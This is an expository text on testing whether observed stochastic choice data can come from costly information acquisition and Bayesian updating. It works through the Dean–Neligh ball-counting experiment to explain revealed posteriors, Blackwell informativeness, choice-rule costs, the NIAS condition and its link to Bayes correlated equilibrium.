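# Testing whether a stochastic choice rule can come from costly information and Bayesian updating

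## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Models of costly information acquisition describe an agent who must make a choice without knowing some relevant fact. The agent decides how much to find out, spends money, time or effort to learn it, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and acts. Economists usually call this theory rational inattention. An outside observer sees little of this process but can, in a suitable experiment, record how often people take each action for each possible value of the fact. Decision theorists have developed tests of whether such an agent could have produced these data. Which test applies, and how much it can rule out, depends on whether the observer also knows what the actions are worth to the agent and what information costs.

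### The ball-counting task

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, use a simple task in Experiment 1.2. A screen shows 100 balls, either 49 red and 51 blue or 51 red and 49 blue. Participants know before the screen appears that the two cases are equally likely. After it appears, they pick one of two actions. Action $a_1$ pays if 49 balls are red, action $a_2$ pays if 51 are red, and a wrong guess pays nothing.

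Participants earn probability points, each of which adds one percentage point to the chance of winning 40 dollars. A correct guess earns 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, depending on the round. Each participant faces each reward level 50 times, with the balls in new positions every time.

There was no time limit and no fee for looking. Participants who finished early had to wait for the others, so hurrying did not let them leave sooner. Anyone could have counted the red balls and been right every time, but Dean and Neligh (2018), in a draft of the same title, report that very few did. They attribute the mistakes to people's unwillingness to trade time and mental effort for a better chance at the prize.

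*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the pooled choices of all participants as four joint tables, one for each reward. Each row below shows one of these tables, with the share of correct guesses added at the end.

| Reward (points) | 49 red, chose $a_1$ | 49 red, chose $a_2$ | 51 red, chose $a_1$ | 51 red, chose $a_2$ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
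| 5 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 95 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The *state*, $\omega$, is the unknown fact on which payoffs depend. This task has two states, $\omega_1$ (49 red) and $\omega_2$ (51 red). The *prior*, $\mu_0$, is the agent's probabilities over states before looking, here one half each. The *menu* is the set of available actions. A *decision problem* is a menu together with the payoff $u_a(\omega)$ of each action in each state. Experiment 1.2 has one menu and four decision problems because the actions stay the same while the rewards change.

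Dean and Neligh paid participants in probability points because an observer cannot see how much more a participant values 40 dollars than 20. Under expected utility theory, however, the value of a chance to win a fixed prize is proportional to that chance. Caplin and colleagues set the value of winning at 100 and of not winning at 0, so a reward of $r$ points is worth $r$, and the observer can treat the payoffs as known.

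The *stochastic choice rule*, $s_a(\omega)$, is the probability of action $a$ when the state is $\omega$. To get it from the joint table, divide each entry by the prior probability of its state. At 5 points,

$$s_{a_1}(\omega_1)=\frac{0.37}{0.5}=0.74,\qquad s_{a_1}(\omega_2)=\frac{0.20}{0.5}=0.40,$$

and $a_2$ takes the rest, 0.26 and 0.60. At 95 points the corresponding figures for $a_1$ are 0.78 and 0.28. Going the other way, the joint table is $\mu_0(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)$, so an observer who knows the prior can use whichever form is handier.

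### Information and its price

A *posterior* is the agent's set of probabilities over states after receiving information. With two states one number is enough, say the probability of 49 red. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a participant can treat the screen in three ways: ignore it, glance at it, or count. A glance leaves an impression that is right 80% of the time, whichever state holds. After an impression of "49 red", Bayes' rule gives

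$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8,$$

and after the opposite impression it gives 0.2. Counting leads to a posterior of 1 or 0. Ignoring the screen leaves the participant at 0.5.

An *information policy* is a probability distribution over posteriors whose average is the prior. Glancing yields posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2, and counting yields 1 and 0, in each case with probability one half each. Both policies average to the prior of 0.5. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, let the agent choose any information policy, since every distribution that averages to the prior comes from some possible signal. We can therefore model the agent's final beliefs without modeling where the agent looked or how the agent counted.

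One policy is *more informative* than another, in David Blackwell's order, if discarding or garbling some of its information produces the other. For example, counting is more informative than glancing, because if someone counts but one time in five reports the opposite of what they found, their report is exactly as informative as a glance.

Many pairs of policies have no ranking. For example, suppose a careless counter completes the count 40% of the time and otherwise loses track and learns nothing. In the ball task, the careless counter is right 70% of the time (0.4 plus half of 0.6), which is worse than the glancer's 80%. Suppose both are also offered a bet that gains 1 if 49 balls are red and loses 9 if 51 are, with the option to decline. The bet is worth taking only if the posterior probability of 49 red balls is above 0.9. The glancer's posterior never gets that high, so the glancer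 earns nothing. The careless counter is certain of 49 red balls one time in five and earns 0.2 on average. Since each policy does better than the other in one of these two problems, neither can be a garbling of the other. By Blackwell's theorem, one policy is more informative than another exactly when it yields at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem.

An *information cost* is a function $C$ that gives each policy a cost in the same units as the payoffs. An infinite cost means the policy is unavailable. Lipnowski and Ravid assume, without loss of generality, that a more informative policy never costs less and that flipping a coin between two policies costs no more than the average of their costs.

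The agent chooses a policy $p$ and a way of acting on it, $\alpha(a\mid\mu)$, which is the probability of taking action $a$ at posterior $\mu$. The problem is

$$\max_{p,\,\alpha}\;\; \sum_{\mu} p(\mu)\sum_{a}\alpha(a\mid\mu)\sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\,u_a(\omega)\;-\;C(p).$$

The triple sum is the gross payoff, which is the expected payoff before subtracting the cost of information. In the ball task, it equals the reward times the probability of a correct guess. Suppose that ignoring the screen costs 0, glancing costs 6 and counting costs 22. Suppose also that mixing these options, or discarding part of the result, costs the same as the options used, and that nothing else is available. The net payoffs are then as follows.

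| Reward $r$ | Ignore: $0.5r$ | Glance: $0.8r-6$ | Count: $r-22$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **2.5** | −2 | −17 |
| 40 | 20 | **26** | 18 |
| 70 | 35 | **50** | 48 |
| 95 | 47.5 | 70 | **73** |

This imaginary agent ignores the screen at 5 points, glances at it at 40 and 70, and counts at 95. Its accuracy would be 50% at 5 points, 80% at 40 and 70, and 100% at 95. The real participants' accuracy rose much less, from 67% to 75%.

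The observer can calculate the gross payoff in the formula from the joint table and the rewards. At 5 points it is $5\times 0.67=3.35$ (Caplin and colleagues print 3.34, from unrounded data). The cost does not appear in the data, so the observer has to infer or assume it.

The general model subtracts the cost of information from the payoff, which Dean and Neligh consider its only substantive assumption. Because costs may be infinite, the formula also covers agents who can learn only up to a fixed limit, agents who can only sort states into coarse groups, and agents who have only one fixed signal.

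Rational inattention began with a hard ceiling on information. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that a person's actions can depend on what they observe only through a communication channel of finite capacity, in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. Sims wanted to apply the idea to macroeconomics, and suggested in a later handbook chapter, *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, that it might provide a unified explanation for some of the frictions and delays in macroeconomics and finance. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, asked which patterns of mistakes are consistent with some information cost, rather than assuming a particular cost and deriving behaviour from it. Earlier economists had similarly asked which purchases are consistent with some set of preferences. In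 a working paper of the same title, Caplin and Dean (2014) also let the agent gather information in stages and stop when satisfied, which is closer to how a person counts balls, and found that the observable conditions stay the same.

### What "could have come from" might mean

The question of whether the 5-point row could have come from costly information and Bayesian updating can mean three things, and the answer can depend on which one is meant.

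*Can some information policy induce the behaviour?* A policy $p$ can *induce* a choice rule $s$ if some way of acting on its posteriors gives exactly the right frequencies:

$$\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\,\alpha(a\mid\mu)\,\mu(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } \omega.$$

This condition does not require the agent to act sensibly, so counting can induce any choice rule. For the 5-point row, the agent can count, then take $a_1$ with probability 0.74 if it finds 49 red and 0.40 if it finds 51. The question is substantive only when some policies are unavailable. A glance that is right 80% of the time can also induce the 5-point row if the agent takes $a_1$ with probability about 0.853 after the impression "49 red" and 0.287 after the other one. A glance that is right only 60% of the time cannot, because no way of acting on it yields 67% correct guesses.

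*Is the behaviour optimal for some cost?* The observer now holds the payoffs fixed and asks whether the choices solve the agent's problem for some cost function $C$. Counting and then randomizing is not optimal under any cost function, because a person who has already counted loses 5 points whenever they pick the wrong action. This does not rule out the frequencies in the 5-point row, since a different policy might produce them through sensible choices. With several decision problems the test is stricter, because the same cost function must work for all of them.

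*Is the behaviour optimal for a given cost?* Under the illustrative cost above, with its values of 0, 6 and 22, the only optimal behaviour at a reward of 5 is to ignore the screen. A person who ignores the screen takes $a_1$ equally often in both states, but the participants took it 74% of the time in one state and 40% in the other. The observer can therefore reject this cost using the 5-point row alone.

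The rejection depends on knowing that a correct guess is worth 5. If the observer did not know this and a correct guess were actually worth 20, ignoring the screen would yield a net payoff of 10 and glancing would yield $16-6=10$, so the agent would be indifferent. An agent who glances about 57% of the time and follows the impression, and otherwise chooses blindly, picking $a_1$ about two times in three, takes $a_1$ with probability 0.74 when 49 balls are red and 0.40 when 51 are. These probabilities match the 5-point row exactly, so optimal behaviour under the cost that the observer rejected can produce that row.

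Lipnowski and Ravid hold the information cost fixed and call a choice rule *rationalizable* if it is optimal, net of that cost, for at least one payoff function. When Caplin and colleagues write that a strategy "rationalizes" data, they hold the payoffs fixed and mean that the strategy both induces the data and is optimal. A reader who misses this difference will think the two papers contradict each other.

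"Unknown payoffs" is also ambiguous. In one extension of their test, Caplin and Dean suppose that the observer knows which prize each action brings in each state but not how much the agent values the prizes. If two actions can lead to the same prize, the value of that prize must be the same for both, which restricts the possible payoffs. Lipnowski and Ravid leave the payoff of every action in every state open. They rely on offering the agent different menus while keeping each action's payoffs fixed, for instance by adding to the two actions in the ball task a third that pays a sure 30 points. As Caplin and colleagues note, the difference between changing the menu and changing the rewards is partly a matter of labeling, since one can always count "$a_1$ for 5 points" and "$a_1$ for 40 points" as separate actions.

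The observer's knowledge of the prior matters too. In an experiment the participants hear the odds in advance. Outside the laboratory this is a strong requirement, and *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes existing revealed-preference tests as confined to settings where the researcher knows both the prior beliefs and the payoffs. With the prior known and the choice frequencies exact, these are the tests that match each state of the observer's knowledge:

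| Payoffs | Information cost | Data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | Not needed | One choice rule, one candidate policy | Comparison with the revealed policy in Blackwell's order |
| Known | Unknown | One decision problem | No Improving Action Switches (NIAS) |
| Known | Unknown, but common to all problems | Several decision problems | NIAS together with No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC) |
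| Known | Unknown, but each policy is either free or unavailable | Several decision problems | No Improving Switches (NIS) |
| Known | Known | One or more decision problems | Optimality conditions for that cost |
| Unknown | Known | One menu | Finite cost and a supporting payoff function |
| Unknown, but fixed for each action | Known | Several menus | Cycle equations |
| Prizes known, their values unknown | Unknown | Several decision problems | Search for values that satisfy NIAS and NIAC |

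## Finding the least information that would produce the behaviour

An observer who has only the joint table can work out the least the agent must have known. Take the 5-point row of the ball-counting task. Participants chose $a_1$ with overall probability $0.37+0.20=0.57$ and $a_2$ with probability $0.13+0.30=0.43$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of 49 red balls in the cases where they chose each action:

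$$\frac{0.37}{0.57}=0.649\ \text{ for } a_1,\qquad \frac{0.13}{0.43}=0.302\ \text{ for } a_2.$$

Caplin and Dean call these numbers *revealed posteriors*. In general, for any action the agent sometimes takes,

$$p_a=\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,s_a(\omega),\qquad \mu_a(\omega)=\frac{\mu_0(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)}{p_a}.$$

The observer drops actions the agent never takes, and merges actions that have the same revealed posterior. For example, suppose the screen had two identical buttons for $a_1$, and participants used the left one for 60% of their $a_1$ choices whatever the state. The left button would have joint probabilities 0.222 and 0.120, the right one 0.148 and 0.080, and both would have a revealed posterior of 0.649. The observer would learn nothing more about the balls from which of the two a participant pressed, so the observer adds the buttons' probabilities, $0.342+0.228$, and gets 0.57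 again.

The result is the *revealed policy*: a posterior of 0.649 with probability 0.57, and a posterior of 0.302 with probability 0.43. It is a proper information policy because its average is the prior: $0.57\times0.649+0.43\times0.302=0.37+0.13=0.5$. The same steps for all four rewards give:

| Reward (points) | Probability of $a_1$ | Posterior after $a_1$ | Probability of $a_2$ | Posterior after $a_2$ |
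|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.649 | 0.43 | 0.302 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.691 | 0.45 | 0.267 |
| 70 | 0.56 | 0.696 | 0.44 | 0.250 |
| 95 | 0.53 | 0.736 | 0.47 | 0.234 |

The two posteriors move apart as the reward rises. With two states, a policy with two posteriors is at least as informative as another policy exactly when the other policy's posteriors all lie between those two. The policy revealed in each row of the table is therefore more informative than the one in the row above.

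### Which policies can induce a choice rule

The revealed policy matters because of a result that Lipnowski and Ravid prove as their Lemma 1, and that earlier papers had proved in less general settings: *a policy can induce a choice rule if and only if it is at least as informative as the rule's revealed policy.*

The proof uses a second description of Blackwell's order. A policy $p$ is at least as informative as $q$ if one can build $p$ by replacing each posterior in $q$ with a spread of posteriors that average to it. Economists then call $p$ a mean-preserving spread of $q$.

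Suppose first that $p$ can induce $s$, so that some way of acting $\alpha$ on the posteriors of $p$ gives the right frequencies. Pick an action $a$ and collect all the occasions on which the agent takes it. On those occasions the agent's true posterior is $\mu$ with probability

$$q^a(\mu)=\frac{p(\mu)\,\alpha(a\mid\mu)}{p_a}.$$

The average of these true posteriors is the revealed posterior $\mu_a$. Since $p$ and $\alpha$ induce $s$, $\sum_\mu p(\mu)\,\alpha(a\mid\mu)\,\mu(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)$, and dividing by $p_a$ gives the average on the left and $\mu_a(\omega)$ on the right. The agent always takes some action, so combining the occasions for all actions recovers $p$. Spreading out each revealed posterior therefore turns the revealed policy into $p$, as we had to show.

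The earlier agent produces the 5-point row from a glance that is right 80% of the time. When this agent takes $a_1$, the true posterior is 0.8 about 74.8% of the time and 0.2 otherwise, so the average posterior is $0.748\times0.8+0.252\times0.2=0.649$.

Someone who watches only the agent's actions cannot know more about the state than the agent does, because the action depends on the state only through the agent's posterior. Caplin and Dean express this for finitely many states as a garbling matrix, whose entries are the agent's probabilities of taking each action at each posterior.

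Now suppose instead that $p$ is at least as informative as the revealed policy. Then for each revealed posterior $\mu_a$ there is a distribution $m(\cdot\mid\mu_a)$ over the posteriors of $p$ that averages to $\mu_a$, and together these distributions make up $p$. Let the agent act by the rule

$$\alpha(a\mid\mu)=\frac{p_a\,m(\mu\mid\mu_a)}{p(\mu)}.$$

These probabilities sum to one across the actions. Substituting them gives the joint probability of action $a$ and state $\omega$ as $p_a\sum_\mu m(\mu\mid\mu_a)\,\mu(\omega)=p_a\,\mu_a(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)$, as required. Counting leads to posteriors of 1 and 0, and the spread of 0.649 puts weight 0.649 on 1 and 0.351 on 0. The formula gives the probability of $a_1$ as $0.57\times0.649/0.5=0.74$ after finding 49 red and $0.57\times0.351/0.5=0.40$ after finding 51, which are the frequencies in the choice rule.

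The lemma rules out some information that a comparison of accuracy would allow. Participants guessed correctly 67% of the time at 5 points, but a glance that is right 68% of the time could not induce the row. Its posteriors are 0.68 and 0.32, and the revealed posterior of 0.302 lies outside that range. Participants leaned towards $a_1$, so their rarer choices of $a_2$ were right 69.8% of the time, and a symmetric glance has to be right at least that often to induce the row.

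A rule that uses finitely many actions has a revealed policy with finitely many posteriors, at most one per action. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) notes that a model with finitely many actions can therefore consider only finitely many signals without excluding any observable choices. Bayesian updating alone rules out no behaviour, since full information can induce any rule. To rule any out, the observer must also assume either that some policies are unavailable or that the agent chooses well.

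### The cost of a choice rule

The *cost of a choice rule*, $\kappa(s)$, is the lowest information cost at which an agent can produce it. By the lemma, the agent has to pick from the policies that are at least as informative as the revealed policy $p^s$. If more information never costs less, the cheapest of these is $p^s$ itself, so

$$\kappa(s)=C(p^s).$$

The agent's problem then becomes a choice among choice rules, with the information policy no longer appearing separately:

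$$\max_s\;\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\sum_a s_a(\omega)\,u_a(\omega)-\kappa(s).$$

This is convenient for the observer, who sees $s$ but never sees the policy.

For example, the mutual information cost with factor $\theta=1$, measured in bits, is the expected fall in Shannon entropy, $-\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\log_2\mu(\omega)$. Entropy is 1 bit at the prior's even odds. At the 5-point row's revealed posteriors it is 0.935 and 0.884 bits, or 0.913 on average, so the expected fall is 0.087 bits. For the 40-, 70- and 95-point rows, the expected fall is 0.133, 0.147 and 0.190 bits.

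Lipnowski and Ravid show that $\kappa$ is convex, meaning that an average of two choice rules never costs more than the average of their costs. The ball data contain an example. Averaging the joint tables for 5 and 95 points gives 0.38, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.33, which matches the 40-point table to the two decimals printed. An agent could produce this average by flipping a coin and then behaving as in one row or the other. When that agent takes $a_1$, the posterior is sometimes 0.649 and sometimes 0.736, but an observer who sees only the action gets their weighted average, 0.691. The averaged rule therefore reveals a policy that is less informative than the average of the two revealed policies. Convexity follows because less information costs no more, and mixing two policies costs no more than the average of their costs. In this example the averaged rule costs strictly less, 0.133 bits against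 an average of 0.138, because discarding any information lowers the cost under mutual information.

They also show that $\kappa$ never jumps upwards at the limit of a sequence of rules, so every payoff function has at least one optimal choice rule. Convexity will help when payoffs are unknown, because payoffs that make a rule optimal correspond to planes that support the graph of $\kappa$ at that rule.

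### Why a convex, monotone cost is enough

Real information costs might violate monotonicity (more information never costs less) or convexity (mixing policies costs no more than the average of their costs). For example, it might take effort to look at a screen and notice only a little. An observer might then worry that a test failed because these assumptions are wrong rather than because the theory is.

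Lipnowski and Ravid remove the worry with their Proposition 7, which lets the agent randomize over policies and incur the expected cost. They start with any cost $\hat C$ that is finite for at least one policy and does not jump upwards at a limit. They then define a new cost $C(p)$ as the lowest expected cost, under $\hat C$, of any lottery over policies whose average is at least as informative as $p$. The new cost is monotone, because a lottery that meets this condition for one policy also meets it for any less informative policy. It is convex, because an agent can mix two lotteries. It also gives every choice rule the same $\kappa$ as $\hat C$ does, because a lottery over policies can induce $s$ exactly when its average is at least as informative as $p^s$.

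The earlier prices were 0 for ignoring the screen, 6 for glancing and 22 for counting. Suppose there is also a half-glance that is right only 60% of the time but costs 8. No sensible agent would pay for it, because glancing one time in three and otherwise tossing a coin is also right 60% of the time, at an expected cost of 2. In the new cost function the half-glance costs 2, and the agent behaves the same under both price lists.

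The same construction gives the cost of the 5-point row, whose revealed policy is not on the list. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the row requires 17 percentage points of extra accuracy. Glancing adds 30 percentage points at a cost of 6, or 0.20 per percentage point, and counting adds 50 at a cost of 22, or 0.44 per percentage point. The row must therefore cost at least $17\times0.20=3.4$. The earlier mixture, which glances about 57% of the time and otherwise chooses blindly, produces the row at that cost, so $\kappa(s)=3.4$.

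Caplin and Dean prove a related result for a finite set of decision problems with known payoffs. If any cost function can explain the data, then so can one that is monotone, assigns a mixture of policies no more than the average of their costs, and assigns zero cost to ignoring the state. They start with costs for the revealed policies only. They then give each less informative policy the lowest cost among the revealed policies that are at least as informative, extend these costs to mixtures, and subtract a constant so that inattention has zero cost.

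This convenience also means that choices cannot reveal whether the agent's actual cost is convex or monotone. At best, the observer can recover the cost that remains once the agent has used every lottery that lowers it and discarded unneeded information.

### Behaviour that is out of reach

If the revealed policy has infinite cost, so does every more informative policy, and no way of learning can produce the behaviour at a finite cost. A choice rule is *feasible* if $\kappa(s)$ is finite. Caplin and Dean cite examples of limits that make some policies infinitely costly, including the hard ceiling in Sims's work, a model by Ellis in which the agent can choose only certain partitions of the states, and one by Verrecchia in which signals are normally distributed.

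Suppose an agent faces a hard limit, so that any policy with mutual information of up to 0.1 bits is free and all others are unavailable. The 5-point row, at 0.087 bits, is feasible. The other three rows are not, and no reward could lead the agent to produce them. *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (Caplin, 2022) treats capacity constraints of all kinds as a special case of costly information, in which the policies revealed by the data all cost the same and every other policy costs infinity. Caplin and colleagues stress that under such a constraint incentives can change which policy people select but cannot enlarge the set they select from.

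Partitions restrict which states the agent can tell apart, whereas a limit on mutual information restricts how much the agent learns. Suppose the screen could show 47, 49, 51 or 53 red balls with equal probability, and the agent can either ignore it or find out whether fewer than 50 balls are red. In both cases, 47 and 49 remain equally likely, so the agent must take each action with the same probability in those two states. A rule that takes $a_1$ with probability 0.75 at 47 and 0.70 at 49 is infeasible, because the revealed posterior for $a_1$ puts more weight on 47 than on 49, and no average of the available posteriors does that. A limit on mutual information would allow such a difference if it were small enough.

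An infeasible rule is never optimal, but a feasible rule may not be optimal either, because feasibility depends only on the information cost, while optimality also depends on payoffs. With prices of 0, 6 and 22, the 5-point row is feasible at a cost of 3.4. At a reward of 5, it earns $3.35-3.4=-0.05$, while ignoring the screen earns 2.5. With a free capacity of 0.2 bits, all four rows are feasible, but an agent who could have the accuracy of the 95-point row for free would have no reason to accept lower accuracy at 5 points.

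### What the agent may have learned besides

The revealed policy is a lower bound on what the agent knew, because if the agent takes the same action at several posteriors, we can recover only their weighted average from the data. If the agent takes each action at only one posterior, the revealed posteriors are the true ones.

Suppose a participant at 5 points has a posterior of 0.95 with probability 0.08, 0.6 with probability 0.49, and 0.302 with probability 0.43. A participant who chooses the likelier state takes $a_1$ at both 0.95 and 0.6. The weighted average of those two posteriors is 0.649, so this participant produces the 5-point row exactly. The extra information doesn't help in the ball task, where this policy and the revealed policy both give 67% correct guesses. It would help with the earlier bet, which is worth taking only at a posterior above 0.9. This participant would accept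 the bet at 0.95 and earn 0.04 on average, while someone who had only the revealed policy's information would always decline.

If the participant chooses optimally, this hidden knowledge has an upper limit. The participant must take $a_1$ only at posteriors of at least 0.5 and $a_2$ only at posteriors of at most 0.5. The most informative policy that meets this condition splits 0.649 into 1 and 0.5, and 0.302 into 0 and 0.5. The participant is then certain of 49 red with probability 0.17, certain of 51 red with probability 0.17, and at even odds otherwise, like someone who finishes the count 34% of the time and otherwise learns nothing. The policies that fit both the 5-point row and optimal choice are those between the revealed policy and this one in Blackwell's order, which rules out full counting because it is more informative than the upper limit.

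The working paper *Rationalizable Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) studies in general what choices show about learning. It refines the mean-preserving spread to take account of optimality, and finds that stronger assumptions about how the agent learns allow the analyst to infer more. One such assumption is that every additional piece of information is costly. An agent who behaves optimally then never acquires information that does not affect the choice of action, so the revealed policy is the policy the agent used. This applies to one agent at a time, but the ball data pool many participants. The 5-point row would look the same if 34% of them had counted every time and the rest had guessed blindly, taking $a_1$ about 61% of the time, in which case no participant would ever have held a belief of 0.649.

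## Testing one decision problem when the payoffs are known

When participants at 5 points chose $a_1$, the probability that 49 balls were red was 0.649. An observer who knows the payoffs can check whether $a_1$ is the better action at that belief. If it is not, participants could have earned more by switching to $a_2$ whenever they chose $a_1$, without learning anything more about the balls.

*No Improving Action Switches*, or NIAS, is the condition that no switch of this kind raises the payoff. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show that it characterizes the choices of a person who updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. Write $P(a,\omega)=\mu_0(\omega)\,s_a(\omega)$ for an entry of the joint table. NIAS requires, for every action $a$ that the agent sometimes takes and every action $b$ on the menu,

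$$\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u_a(\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_\omega P(a,\omega)\,u_b(\omega).$$

The left side is the payoff from the occasions on which the agent takes $a$, and the right side is the payoff the agent would have received by taking $b$ on those occasions instead. Dividing both sides by $p_a$ turns the joint probabilities into the revealed posterior, so NIAS holds exactly when each action is a best choice at its revealed posterior.

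### The 5-point table with equal and unequal rewards

With 5 points for either correct guess, participants earned $0.37\times5=1.85$ points from their choices of $a_1$ and would have earned $0.20\times5=1.00$ by choosing $a_2$ instead. They earned 1.50 points from their choices of $a_2$ and would have earned 0.65 by choosing $a_1$ instead. Both inequalities hold. The reward multiplies both sides of each inequality and cancels, so the observer only has to compare entries in the other three tables, and all three pass.

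The test is lenient here. When the states are equally likely and the rewards equal, both inequalities reduce to the requirement that the agent take $a_1$ at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Caplin and Martin (2011), in a working paper of the same title, give an example that translates into a participant who takes $a_1$ 90% of the time when 49 balls are red and 70% of the time when 51 are. This participant satisfies NIAS despite guessing wrong in most of the 51-red rounds.

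NIAS would fail if the choices were the same but a correct $a_2$ earned 15 points, three times as much as a correct $a_1$. Participants' choices of $a_1$ would still have added 1.85 points to their average earnings, but choosing $a_2$ on the same trials would have added $0.20\times15=3.00$. Someone who always took $a_2$, without looking at the screen, would have earned 7.50 points on average, against 6.35 for these choices. With these rewards, $a_1$ is worth taking only at a posterior of at least 0.75, and participants chose it at 0.649. For these choices, NIAS fails whenever a correct $a_2$ earns more than $0.37/0.20=1.85$ times as much as a correct $a_1$.

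An action that nobody takes can also make NIAS fail. With equal rewards of 5 again, suppose the menu had included a third button that paid a sure 3.3 points, and participants never pressed it. Their average payoff was 3.35, more than they would have earned by pressing any one button throughout, so they satisfy a weaker condition that Caplin and Martin call No Improving Blind Switches. NIAS still fails, because their choices of $a_1$ contributed 1.85 to this average and the sure payment would have contributed $0.57\times3.3=1.88$. Participants would have earned more by replacing their choices of $a_1$ with the sure payment and keeping their choices of $a_2$.

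### Why the test allows for hidden knowledge

The revealed posterior may be an average of several beliefs, so it is not obvious that an agent who chooses well at each true belief must also appear to choose well at the average. The proof is short. Suppose the agent uses a policy $p$ and a way of acting $\alpha$, and takes $a$ only at posteriors where $a$ is best. At each such posterior $\mu$, and for every alternative $b$,

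$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,[u_a(\omega)-u_b(\omega)]\ge 0.$$

We multiply this inequality by $p(\mu)\,\alpha(a\mid\mu)$, the probability that the agent has posterior $\mu$ and takes $a$, and sum over all posteriors. The weights on each state add up to $P(a,\omega)$ because $p$ and $\alpha$ induce the choice rule, so the sum is the NIAS inequality. It holds because an action that is best at several beliefs is also best at their average.

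The participant from the previous section chose $a_1$ at a posterior of 0.95 with probability 0.08 and at 0.6 with probability 0.49. With equal rewards of 5, the advantage of $a_1$ over $a_2$ is 4.5 points at the first belief and 1 point at the second. The weighted sum is $0.08\times4.5+0.49\times1=0.85$. The observer sees neither belief but can calculate the same 0.85 from the joint table as $5\times(0.37-0.20)$.

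The cost of information depends on the policy the agent chooses, not on the actions the agent then takes, so the agent should still take the best action at each posterior. NIAS is therefore necessary under every information cost.

An action can be best at the average of several beliefs but wrong at some of them, so a table can satisfy NIAS even if the decision maker did not always choose the best action given their beliefs.

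### A cost that explains every table satisfying NIAS

Suppose that a joint table satisfies NIAS, and let $q$ be its revealed policy. Define an information cost by

$$C(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } q \text{ is at least as informative as } p,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under $C$, the agent can use $q$ or any less informative policy for free, and no other policy is available. By Blackwell's theorem, a less informative policy cannot have a higher gross payoff than $q$, so $q$ is an optimal choice. By NIAS, each action is optimal at its revealed posterior. If two actions share a revealed posterior, both are optimal there, and the agent can randomize between them in the observed proportions. Acting on $q$ in this way reproduces the joint table, so the observed behaviour is optimal under $C$.

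For the 5-point table, participants with this cost function get posteriors of 0.649 and 0.302 at no cost and can learn nothing more. They earn 3.35 points, the most anyone with this information can earn. The cost function is monotone because garbling an available policy gives another available policy, and convex because mixing two available policies also gives one.

So when the observer places no restriction on the cost, data from one decision problem can reject costly information acquisition only by violating NIAS. Such data also leave the size of the cost largely open. Suppose participants can ignore the screen for free, use the revealed policy at some effort cost, or randomize between the two at the expected cost, and have no other options. The 5-point behaviour is then optimal for any cost of the revealed policy from 0 to $3.35-2.5=0.85$ points.

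One table also cannot separate costly information from a fixed limit on what people can perceive. Caplin and colleagues test for such limits with No Improving Switches, which is the same condition as NIAS when there is only one decision problem. Caplin and Dean point out that NIAS characterizes Bayesian behaviour whether or not the agent chose attention rationally, so a participant who paid far too much for a hint would pass as easily as one who paid little. To test whether the agent chose information rationally, the observer needs several decision problems and the condition NIAC.

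### The same inequality in the theory of information design

Game theorists reached this inequality from a different starting point. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, ask which outcomes are possible when players may see signals beyond those the analyst knows about. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, explain the idea using a designer who cannot force anyone to act but can decide what they learn. The designer recommends an action to each player, with probabilities that may depend on the state. A recommendation rule is *obedient* if every player wants to follow the recommendation they receive. Obedient rules are the *Bayes correlated equilibria* of the game.

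With one player who has no other information, obedience matches NIAS term for term, except that the probability of recommending an action replaces the probability of taking it. Bergemann and Morris rely on the revelation principle: the designer can relabel any signal with the action it leads to, and the player will still want to take that action. The construction above uses the same argument to give the agent one posterior per action.

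In their main example, a firm decides whether to invest when a good state and a bad state are equally likely. Investing gains $x<1$ in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. If the firm invests with probability $p_G$ in the good state and $p_B$ in the bad one, obedience requires $p_G\ge p_B/x$. The ball task with a tripled reward is this problem with $x=1/3$, because taking $a_1$ rather than $a_2$ gains 5 points if 49 balls are red and loses 15 if 51 are. The condition fails, as found above, because $p_G=0.74$ is less than $3p_B=3\times0.40=1.20$.

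Bergemann and Morris also consider players who have some information of their own, and show that this tightens the obedience constraints. An observer who knows that the agent had certain information for free can apply these tighter constraints. Suppose every participant had a free glance that was right 80% of the time. Following it would have earned 4 points on average at a reward of 5. Participants earned 3.35, so the 5-point table would be inconsistent with optimal choice, although it satisfies NIAS.

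### When the observer does not know the payoffs

An observer who does not know the payoffs can ask whether any payoffs satisfy NIAS. Some always do, because switching actions never helps if all actions have the same payoff in each state. Caplin and Martin, and later Caplin and Dean, therefore require at least one inequality to be strict. If the observer knows the prior, the entries of the joint table are known and the inequalities are linear in the payoffs, so a linear program can determine whether suitable payoffs exist.

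How much this test can reject depends on what the observer still knows. Suppose the observer knows that a correct guess brings one prize and a wrong guess another, but not what either is worth. In an example from Caplin and Martin, adapted here to the ball task, 49 red balls are 80% likely and the participant tosses a coin to choose between the two actions. The participant should always take $a_1$ if the prize for a correct guess is worth more, and always take $a_2$ if the prize for a wrong guess is worth more. The data therefore fit only if the participant is indifferent between the prizes, which the strictness requirement excludes.

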